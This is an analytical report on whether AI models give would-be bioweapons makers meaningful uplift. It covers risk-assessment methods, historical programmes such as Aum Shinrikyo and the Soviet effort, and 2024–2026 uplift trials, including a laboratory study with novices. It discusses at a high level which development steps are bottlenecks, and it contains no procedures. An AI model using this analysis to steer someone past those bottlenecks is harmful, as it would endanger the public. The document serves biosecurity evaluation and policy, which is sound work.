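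These findings describe the tools of early 2025. The committee named developments that could overturn them, including models that accurately predict how pathogens behave, designs that need hardly any laboratory testing, and better automated laboratories. Automation matters most for the bottleneck because it could ease the building and testing that people still have to do when they use design tools. Anyone who relies on the findings in late 2026 should first check how much each development has progressed.

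The National Academies recommended an "if-then" strategy for keeping its assessment current. If researchers assemble a certain kind of dataset, evaluators should watch for models with the ability that such data makes possible. If such a model appears, evaluators should watch for its products and assess the risk using the four factors from 2018. The strategy starts with data because building a capable model usually requires good data first. For example, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades.

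*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary from the University of Virginia, praises the strategy for avoiding restrictions based on speculation. The strategy gives evaluators something definite to look for, but it depends on them being able to see the data. A company or a state could assemble a dataset privately, and a new training method might need much less data than AlphaFold did. The amount of data can also be a poor guide. A public archive holds more than 15 million genomes of the virus that causes COVID-19, but researchers have measured how the variants behave for only a small fraction of them.

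### Event trees

Unlike the two committees, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to put a number on the risk, in a bioterrorism risk assessment completed in 2006. The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that starts from a single event and branches wherever things could go differently. Engineers developed the method to study nuclear reactor accidents, where a branch might represent a valve that either opens or sticks.

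In a tree for terrorism, many branches are choices. Suppose experts give a 10% chance that a group starts a plot in a given year, a 20% chance that it picks a certain target, a 30% chance that it picks a certain weapon, and a 25% chance that the attack then works. The chance of that sequence is 0.15%. If the attack would kill 1,000 people, the sequence contributes 1.5 expected deaths a year. Adding up the expected deaths from all the sequences that involve the same weapon gives the risk from that weapon.

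The DHS assessment did this for 28 biological agents. DHS took the probabilities from dozens of weapons experts and the casualty estimates from computer simulations, then ranked the agents by risk. It then asked for an outside review. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical mistakes, needlessly complicated probability models, and far more detail than the data could support.

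The reviewers' main objection was to how the tree handled attackers. Five of them explain it in Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. Terrorists pick the target and weapon that best serve their aims, but the experts had estimated the chance that they would pick a given target much as they would estimate the chance of an earthquake. The reviewers wanted the analysis to derive the attacker's choice instead of starting with a fixed probability for it.

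Parnell and colleagues also argue that, before the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts using an event tree would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to aeroplanes as weapons. Multiplying those probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant. This criticism is only partly fair, because an event tree adds up the probabilities of all its branches. If a group might attack any of 100 targets, an attack on each one looks unlikely, but the total chance of an attack stays the same.

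Fixed probabilities cause larger errors when some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose a group has ten possible targets, and an attack would have a 1% chance of success at nine of them and a 50% chance at the tenth. If the experts assume the group is equally likely to attack any of the ten, the tree gives an average chance of success of 5.9%. A group that knows which target is weak will attack that one and have a 50% chance of success.

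### The reply from DHS

In a technical review of a draft of the critique, DHS (2008) replied that its experts had not treated terrorists like earthquakes, because the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had discussed what terrorists want and how they decide, and had allowed for this in their estimates. DHS also said that all but one of the alleged mathematical errors were misunderstandings by the reviewers, and that the remaining one had not affected the results.

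DHS's stronger argument against the models that the reviewers preferred was that they assume an attacker knows which choices will cause the most harm. Biological attacks involve many complicated steps with unintuitive effects, and DHS pointed out that even the American government, after years of research, could not always predict their consequences. A realistic model would need to include what terrorists believe about the consequences, and there is even less information about those beliefs than about what terrorists do.

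In the example of the ten targets, the two sides describe opposite ends of a range. A group that chooses at random has a 5.9% chance of success, and a group that knows everything has a 50% chance. A real group's chance is probably somewhere in between, unless its information is bad enough to steer it away from the weak target. Running both calculations shows how much the chance of success depends on what the attacker knows, which is more informative than either figure alone.

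DHS had also run a simpler analysis that scored the agents on several criteria, and it reported that this confirmed 75% to 80% of the event tree's priorities. The agreement is some evidence that the ranking didn't depend on the details of one model, but if both methods relied on the same experts, any mistake those experts shared would have appeared in both. The agreement also supports the reviewers' complaint about complexity, since a much simpler method gave most of the same answers.

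The two sides also disagreed about relative rankings. DHS had expressed the risk from each agent as a share of the total, which it set at 100. The reviewers objected that this hid how large the risks were, and DHS replied that the officials who used the results wanted priorities. Shares are enough for setting priorities, but they can't measure uplift that affects every agent at once, because the shares would stay the same while the total rose.

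### Attackers who respond

Gerald Brown, one of the reviewers, took the argument further with the risk analyst Tony Cox. Brown and Cox imagine that a defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns of the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. It carries out the third, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker has seen it. A different attacker, unsure of its own abilities, might try whatever the experts rated most likely to succeed, and then any ranking would appear correct.

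Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another example, attack A has a 30% chance of success, attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can either protect heavily against one attack, which would save 900,000 of those lives, or lightly against both, which would save 800,000 whichever attack came.

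If the attacker knows only these odds, it will choose B. Heavy protection against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, and light protection against both saves 480,000. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. Six times in ten it learns that B would succeed, and goes ahead. The other four times it switches to A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Heavy protection against B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but light protection against both now saves 576,000. Light protection is now the better defence, even though the defender's estimates of A and B were right.

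The attacker's overall chance of success has also risen, from 60% to 72%, although neither attack has become easier. A tool that helps attackers investigate their options can therefore provide uplift without making any step easier. The attacker makes the fewest attempts when it can investigate both attacks, because it will sometimes give up. Brown and Cox suggest that the defender's risk is also lowest then, but the chance of a successful attack is still 72%, which is higher than if the attacker could investigate nothing.

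They recommend that defenders give each attack a range of probabilities consistent with what they know, rather than a single probability, and choose the defence whose worst expected loss within those ranges is smallest.

Barry Ezell, who helped prepare the DHS reply, objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot account for knowledge that only the attacker has. Ezell also complained that their toy examples did not prove that their methods would work on a real problem. They replied that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about that, but any replacement for the event tree would still need the same missing information about attackers.

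Parnell and colleagues summarise three replacements that the reviewers had proposed. The first treats both sides' moves as decisions and only what neither side controls as chance. The second has three levels, in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and responds, and the defender then copes with the attack using what it has bought. The third is a game-theory model that varies the consequences at random to reflect uncertainty about them. All three calculate which action would serve the attacker best, so they can show attackers switching actions when a defence or a tool changes the odds.

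The dispute matters more for steps that depend on an attacker's choices than for laboratory procedures. A fixed estimate of how often a laboratory procedure fails is reasonable for a given attacker, because the failure rate does not depend on anyone's assessment of the risk. But attackers can change their target, timing or route when the odds change. An estimate of uplift should therefore compare the best plan available to an attacker who has the tool with the best plan available without it. Suppose a group's best route has a 6% chance of success and its second-best has a 1% chance. If a tool raises the second route's chance to 10%, the group can switch and gain four percentage points. An analyst who assumed that the group would keep to its original route would find no uplift.

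## What do past weapons programmes show about where projects fail?

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme outside any government. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in three other countries. The head of its biological work had done doctoral studies in virology, another senior member was a medical doctor, and the leadership was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. On several occasions in the early 1990s, the cult released in and around Tokyo the biological material it had made, but as far as anyone knows, these releases harmed nobody.

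*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) investigated the cult's weapons programme by interviewing its former leaders, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early part of the project, concludes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult's attempt at biological weapons failed for several reasons, most of which would have been enough on their own. The cult probably never obtained a harmful organism. If it had, it would probably have struggled with production, and its delivery was so crude that few outsiders would have fallen ill. A tool that only helped the cult obtain a harmful organism would have left it with the production and delivery problems.

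Some of the cult's technical problems had operational causes. It avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared investigators could trace its purchases, so it had to rely on worse sources. In 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a weapons facility on the land. The cult expected a raid, dismantled its facilities and did not return to biological weapons in earnest until 1992. Bleek thinks bungling contributed as much to the failure as the difficulty of the work did. A more careful group with the same resources might have got further.

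In 1995 the cult's chemical weapons programme released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000, according to figures quoted by Lawfare. The chemical and biological programmes had the same leaders, wealth and need for secrecy, so none of these can fully explain why only the chemical programme killed anyone. Danzig's explanation, in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), is that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". The comparison is imperfect because different people did the work, and the cult's attempts to assassinate individuals with other chemical agents failed. The case also shows a group moving to another route when the first one didn't work.

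### Five programmes compared

Most governments were also disappointed, despite having far more money and staff than Aum. In her 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons* and her 2014 book of the same name, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this to how the programmes organised their work. The book compares five programmes, partly through interviews with former weapons scientists. The table gives the book's figures for time and money.

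| Programme | Time and money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years, $35 billion | Several working weapons, but none using genetically engineered organisms |
| United States | 27 years, $700 million | A small arsenal that did not suit the armed forces |
| Iraq | 20 years, with over $80 million in the last five | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years, over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
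| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years, $10 million | No working biological weapon |

On these figures the Soviet Union spent fifty times as much as the United States. It had also started twenty years earlier, yet Ben Ouagrham-Gormley judges that by the 1960s the two programmes had achieved about the same results. In its last two decades the Soviet programme expanded enormously and concentrated on engineered organisms, but that work never got past exploratory research.

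The best evidence in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that access to technology was not the main obstacle is a transfer between two Soviet sites. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive instructions to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff had everything that an analyst who tracks purchases and documents would look for, but they could not make the weapon until some of the designers came to work alongside them. Even then, they needed three more years to adapt the process to the site. The transfer took five years in all, and the final weapon differed from the original.

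### Organisation, continuity and integration

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes such delays to where knowledge is held. Individuals hold some of it, and may not even realise that one of their habits is essential to an experiment. Teams hold some that no single member has in full, so if a team breaks up, each person leaves with a part and the rest tends to disappear. Organisations hold more in their routines. Continuity therefore matters as much as recruitment. In the early 2000s, for example, the American government struggled to reproduce a foam used in its own Trident missile warheads because experienced staff had retired. Aum lost knowledge in a similar way when it moved its operations out of Tokyo.

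Projects also have to combine the work of different specialists, and the product of each step has to be usable in the next. If a project has five steps, each with a 90% chance of success, its overall chance of success is 59%. If each of the four handovers between steps also has only a 70% chance of going well, that falls to 14%. An analyst who tested each step separately, and gave every team a perfect product to start from, would miss most of the difficulty.

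A group may fail to keep its programme secret, and secrecy also lowers its chances at the technical steps. Covert programmes tend to choose people for loyalty, keep teams apart and discourage the open discussion through which scientists catch mistakes. Iraq replaced professional scientists with supporters of the ruling party. In the Soviet Union, facilities were far apart, political officials interfered in scientific work, and staff sometimes falsified results. Openness did not guarantee success, though. The American programme suffered from repeated reorganisations and low priority, and it had nobody to keep political leaders informed and committed.

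Better instructions from a new tool would not have made the Iraqi scientists more competent or the Soviet managers more honest. A smaller team of the kind Sandbrink envisaged would find secrecy easier, but on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account it would probably lack some of the knowledge it needed, because no one person can have every kind of knowledge a project requires.

### Objections to the organisational explanation

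Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, contains four scholars' reviews of the book and a reply from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. One reviewer, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, objects that the book doesn't define success clearly. Armed forces want weapons that they can aim, that have predictable effects and that spare their own troops. A group that only wants to kill many people doesn't need any of these features. Hymans argues that the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town, although the Soviets did not begin large-scale tests of their anthrax weapon until years later.

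Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a programme succeeds if it produces a weapon that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By this standard the American and Soviet programmes succeeded and the other three failed. She regards the leak as an accident with an unfinished product. Her definition is clear, but it doesn't remove Hymans's worry. If an unfinished product could have killed thousands, some of the steps that held up the Soviet programme would not be bottlenecks for a less demanding attacker.

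Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its organisation was so bad. He suggests that its size may have let scientists escape Moscow's control, while those in Iraq's much smaller programme could not escape Baghdad's. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in every Soviet facility, and she credits the programme's achievements to a few capable directors who worked around them. She adds that South Africa's programme was free of political control, and its director used that freedom to enrich himself.

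Neither of them can settle the matter, because the book names eight factors, three inside a programme and five outside it, and five programmes are too few to show how much each contributed. Bad organisation can also hide the effect of technology. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, notes that the Soviet programme had so many problems that its failure with genetic engineering is a poor test of whether genetic engineering could help someone else.

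### How much of the skill can be put into words?

Tacit knowledge matters for AI because a chatbot mainly supplies explicit knowledge. If the missing skill can only be learned at a bench beside someone who has it, better text will not help much. NCEEER's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan, concludes that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure were not enough to make a militarily useful weapon, which also required the accumulated experience of the people who had worked there.

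Other scholars who take tacit knowledge seriously are more cautious about what it can prove. Kathleen Vogel's *Bioweapons proliferation* argues that existing ideas of tacit knowledge are not good enough for assessing the threat or designing policy against it. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, complain that debates about bioterrorism often neglect tacit knowledge, but they also find that information and communications technology has partly eroded it. Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has recorded it yet, and a video, for instance, can show a hand movement that a written method leaves out.

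In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go much further, arguing that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their historical evidence includes a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and scientists who have documented the steps for producing some viruses. From these cases they derive a list of what a technical project needs to succeed, all of which a language model can describe in words. They also questioned three models from 2024 about one demanding virology task and judged that all three gave accurate guidance. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

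The Norwegian case is limited as evidence. It concerns chemistry, where Danzig also thinks a recipe may be enough. Bleek notes that the bomber's manifesto advocated biological weapons too, but that no evidence has emerged that he obtained the organism he wrote about or the means to produce it. He may have found biology too hard, or he may have preferred a bomb. Brent and McKelvey also chose someone who succeeded, so the case shows that one person could manage without a teacher, but it doesn't show how often people can.

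The tests measured how well the models could describe the work, not what a beginner could do with the description. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a beginner could not recognise the errors in an AI model's instructions, and that even flawless instructions would need adapting to local equipment and conditions. Newer models may well make fewer errors, which would weaken her first point more than her second.

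Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence also has gaps. The Soviet factory was learning to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, and a small group working on a small scale might need much less shared knowledge. Brent and McKelvey mostly ask whether words can get someone through a technical step, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asks whether a group can complete all the steps and connect them. Both sides could be right, because a model might make one hard step much easier and still leave most groups unable to finish.

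Several kinds of evidence could narrow the disagreement. Laboratory trials with novices would test it most directly. If Brent and McKelvey are right, novices with a good model should complete physical work that novices without one cannot. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, novices with a model should still get stuck when something unexpected happens. Having the same people carry a harmless product through several connected steps would test integration too. Researchers could also study how long legitimate laboratories take to set up a process developed elsewhere. If AI models have made tacit knowledge less of a barrier, new sites should need less time and fewer visits from the original team than they used to. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes that the National Academies or the National Institutes of Health observe scientists who use AI in their experiments and record where they have difficulty.

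### A small and selective record

Analysts usually learn about a weapons programme because someone defects, police or inspectors find it, or there is an attack. Groups that give up after a few weeks mostly leave no trace, so the known cases probably understate how often projects fail early. Large programmes can stay hidden too. The Arms Control Association notes that outsiders knew very little about Soviet biological weapons work between 1972 and 1989, when the first scientist defected. A list of programmes compiled in 1985 could easily have left out the biggest one. Governments may know of other cases, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks is confidential.

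The record is thinnest for the last steps, because few projects reach them. Suppose ten groups attempt a weapon, nine fail at production, and the tenth produces one but fails to deliver it. All the evidence about delivery then comes from one group. That group had a 95% chance of failing if delivery works one time in twenty, and a 50% chance if it works half the time, so its failure barely helps to distinguish a very hard step from a moderately hard one.

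This may be why scholars disagree about which step stopped Aum. Bleek thinks that obtaining a dangerous organism is probably the greatest difficulty for terrorists, followed by delivery. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks organisms are relatively easy to obtain and the main difficulty is turning them into weapons. Aum's crude methods would probably have failed at the later steps, but if it never had a dangerous organism, those steps were never properly tested.

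### Why attacks are rare

Experts have often expected more attacks than there have been. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's subway attack, several public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Adalja (2015) recalls in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* that a US commission warned in 2008 of an attack by 2013, most likely a biological one. These predictions failed, which suggests that the forecasters overestimated something, but it could have been the attackers' ability, their number or their interest.

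The rarity of past attacks is a poor guide to what would happen if a bottleneck disappeared, because it doesn't show how many groups tried. Suppose two groups attempt an attack over a decade, each with a 5% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.1, the same as if a hundred groups tried with a 0.1% chance each. If a tool raised every group's chance to 50%, the expected number would rise to one with two groups and to 50 with a hundred.

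Bioterrorist attacks are probably rare partly because few attackers are interested in them. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, reports that only one since the 1980s has killed anyone, the anthrax letters of 2001. Biological weapons are hard to aim and time as well as to make, and for almost any purpose an attacker would do better with a bomb or a gun. Olvera adds that AI models also help with planning bomb and gun attacks, so they may not make biological weapons more attractive by comparison.

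Knowing how many people already have the ability would help, but estimates vary widely. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and more with the private sector included. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network estimated 40 to 70 in total. Montague began with a larger population but assumed that only one person in 100 could use a laboratory unsupervised for long enough without anyone noticing. Without that assumption, his figure would be 4,000 to 7,000. Most of the gap therefore comes from this operational step, although the two also disagreed about how hard one of the technical steps was.

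Ability and interest also affect each other. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his organisation became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Aum's leader, by contrast, suspected after his cult's failures that American warnings were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. A record from years when success looked unlikely would not show how many groups might try if a new tool made success look more likely.

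### Old failures and new tools

All five programmes in the table began before the internet was in wide use and ended before anyone could ask a language model for advice. Their overall failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of today's. The reasons for their failures are more useful, because an analyst can consider whether a particular tool would have prevented each one.

A competent adviser might have told Aum that its product was harmless. The cult could then have given up sooner or corrected the problem, but if it had corrected the problem, it would still have faced the later steps. At the Soviet factory, a model that could answer questions at any hour might have replaced some of the designers' visits, but only where the designers could have put their knowledge into words. It could not have shortened the years of testing by much unless it also reduced the number of tests. In Iraq, the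 leadership chose unqualified people and frightened them. Advice would have helped little, because the staff could not judge it and were afraid to report bad results.

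## How can a test show that a tool eases a hard step?

An uplift trial is the most direct test. Some people attempt a step with the tool, similar people attempt it with only the baseline, and researchers compare how many succeed. Nobody can safely run such a trial on a real biological weapon, and even a trial with a harmless substitute takes weeks in a laboratory, so researchers also use quicker tests. Models answer questions, or people write plans or solve problems at a computer. These tests are less like the steps that stop real projects, so an analyst who relies on them has to assume more about whether the results apply to those steps.

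### Question sets

A question set measures what a model can do by itself. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about what has gone wrong in difficult experiments and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that three dozen leading experts who took portions of the test averaged 22%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

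These scores are good evidence that models can give advice that used to require a specialist, but weaker evidence about who could do the work. Virologists who get nearly four in five of the questions wrong still run successful laboratories, so the test must leave out much of what makes someone good at the job. The best models also get about two in five of the questions wrong, and a beginner may not be able to tell which answers are wrong.

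The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The report gives a score for only the 107 text questions out of the 279 questions it counts. The other 172 require images, so the score isn't directly comparable with one from the full test.

A low score on written questions can be more useful than a high one, because a model that does much worse than specialists is unlikely to be able to coach a beginner through a specialist's work. METR notes that AI companies could once use low scores to help rule out risks, but that models now outperform experts on most of these tests.

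Some newer tests use messier data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) warns that tests built on charts and images from scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work. It introduces 100 tasks that use raw data instead.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real projects up to a point where the researchers had to make a decision, and asked the agents to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. This is a company's own test with only 20 tasks, and it marks agents against the laboratory's actual decision,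 which may not have been the only good choice. Still, the results suggest that a model can be good at answering a specialist's question and much worse at deciding what to do next, which is where a beginner would need the most help.

### Written plans

In an early uplift trial at RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 36 experts, students and novices to plan biological attacks with either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. Plans scored slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

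OpenAI's trial, also from 2024, compared GPT-4 plus the internet with the internet alone. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students wrote answers about creating a biological threat, which graders marked out of ten. Accuracy scores with GPT-4 were 0.88 points higher for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students, but these differences weren't statistically significant either. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards, so refusals probably don't explain why they gained so little.

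Trials of later models found more uplift. In 2025 Anthropic reported that novices wrote somewhat better plans with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the uplift in Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 as notable, and reports that it contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The paper also criticises earlier uplift studies for using as few as eight to ten participants. In a group of ten, one person who scores 90 instead of 40 raises the average by five points.

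Anthropic has since tested specialists too. In its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview (2026), biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. The average score was 1.7 times as high with a model, but no plan was fully workable with or without it. If any serious mistake makes a plan fail, a model can remove most of the mistakes without producing a successful plan. The next model might then produce many successful plans by removing the last mistake.

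These trials showed no uplift in 2024 and clear uplift in 2026. Better models probably explain part of the rise, but the trials also differed in their participants, tasks, marking and safeguards, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

### Problems at a computer

A model's test score doesn't show whether an ordinary person can get the same answers from it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had non-scientific backgrounds. Over two months, they answered several sets of biology questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one longer task, either with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The models dated from the first half of 2025 and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

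Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.5, which is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, compared with 22% for the experts. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

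The novices often did worse with the models than the models did alone. On a test of molecular biology, novices with models scored 25%, while experts scored 33% and the best model scored 49% alone. Many participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Someone who can't judge the answers may reject a correct one.

Participants did no better with models on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology problem for which everyone had received the key scientific paper. They scored 58% with the internet alone and 53% with models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper removed the need to search the literature, so participants only had to interpret it. If so, much of the models' benefit on such problems may come from finding the right information, and an attacker who already has it would gain less. The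 evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and some models refused to help with it.

### Laboratory work

A 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a practical biology task. Those with an AI model seemed to do slightly better, but ten people were too few to tell. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run with the research non-profit Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 people had only the internet.

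The participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The models available were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Three core tasks used a harmless virus to represent parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Two other tasks tested basic measurement skills. The participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

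Four people with models and five with only the internet completed all three core tasks. The table shows the results for each task, with percentages calculated from the published differences and ratios. The 95% interval is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
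| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Core: growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Core: assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Measuring genetic material | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

The models seem to have helped most with growing cells. Participants with the models succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with the models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. This is weaker evidence than the main result because the comparison excludes people who dropped out and is one of several that Hong and colleagues made.

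Growing cells was also the easiest of the three core tasks. More than half of the internet group succeeded at it, although specialists had expected it to be hard because people usually learn it from a teacher. By the product rule, a model that raised success at this task to 100% and changed nothing else could multiply the chance of completing all three by at most 1.8. The bottlenecks for these novices were assembling DNA and producing the virus.

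The same few people seem to have succeeded at both assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who produced it had already completed two core tasks. If success at producing the virus had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, about 2% of the internet group, or one or two people, would have completed all three tasks. In fact 6.6% did, or five people. The numbers are small, but they fit the earlier example, in which a few capable groups account for most of the successes.

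Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked at partial progress. They divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and found that the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 points they monitored. Anyone who reaches a late point has also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to show up at later points too, which makes this result weaker than it sounds. But it is some evidence that models helped people to get started and to get further.

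After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models would make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a modest reduction to a large improvement, though they estimated the chance of some improvement at about 86%.

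The same statistical model directly estimated that completing all three core tasks becomes 1.3 times as likely. Cubing 1.4 would give almost 3 times, but that calculation ignores differences between tasks and between people, which the model allowed for.

### What the null result rules out

A null result is one that shows no clear difference, which can happen when a tool has no effect or when a trial is too small to detect one. A rough calculation (author's arithmetic) shows how much this trial could detect. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the groups would vary by chance from one trial to another, is

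√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 percentage points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7.5 points on either side of the observed difference of −1.4. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −9 to +6 points. The published interval, −9.9 to +6.9, comes from a method that suits small counts better.

Both intervals are evidence against a very large effect. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, a gain of 21 percentage points. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, a gain of 15 points. Both gains are well outside the interval. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence" in its summary that there was no large effect, which seems the right level of confidence.

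A smaller gain could still matter a great deal. The data are compatible with models making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the usual two-sided test (author's arithmetic).

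The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models would have let a quarter of such novices finish these tasks in eight weeks. It doesn't show that the models left the novices' chances unchanged, so a policymaker who hears that the models "did not help" could draw the wrong conclusion.

### Why high scores and a null result can both be right

The writer of a test question has already noticed what matters, described it in the right terms and asked something that has an answer. A novice in a laboratory has to do all of that alone. Hong and colleagues share Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's concern that novices may not recognise errors, and add that novices may not know what to ask next. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

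Small error rates also compound. A model that gets each of ten independent pieces of advice right 90% of the time will get all ten right only about 35% of the time. An expert can catch some of the errors before they do damage, but a novice may discover one only after a failed attempt and may not know which piece of advice was wrong.

Text may also be a poor way to teach some of the work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less confident that the models were helping, while those without became more confident that models would have helped. These results fit the view that some laboratory skill is tacit, but they don't show how many of the failures came from a lack of it.

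Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) investigated those failures in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right components and a suitable method, and neither choice required practical skill. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested components, and 56 of them requested the right ones, according to the original analysis. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so hands-on work looked like the bottleneck.

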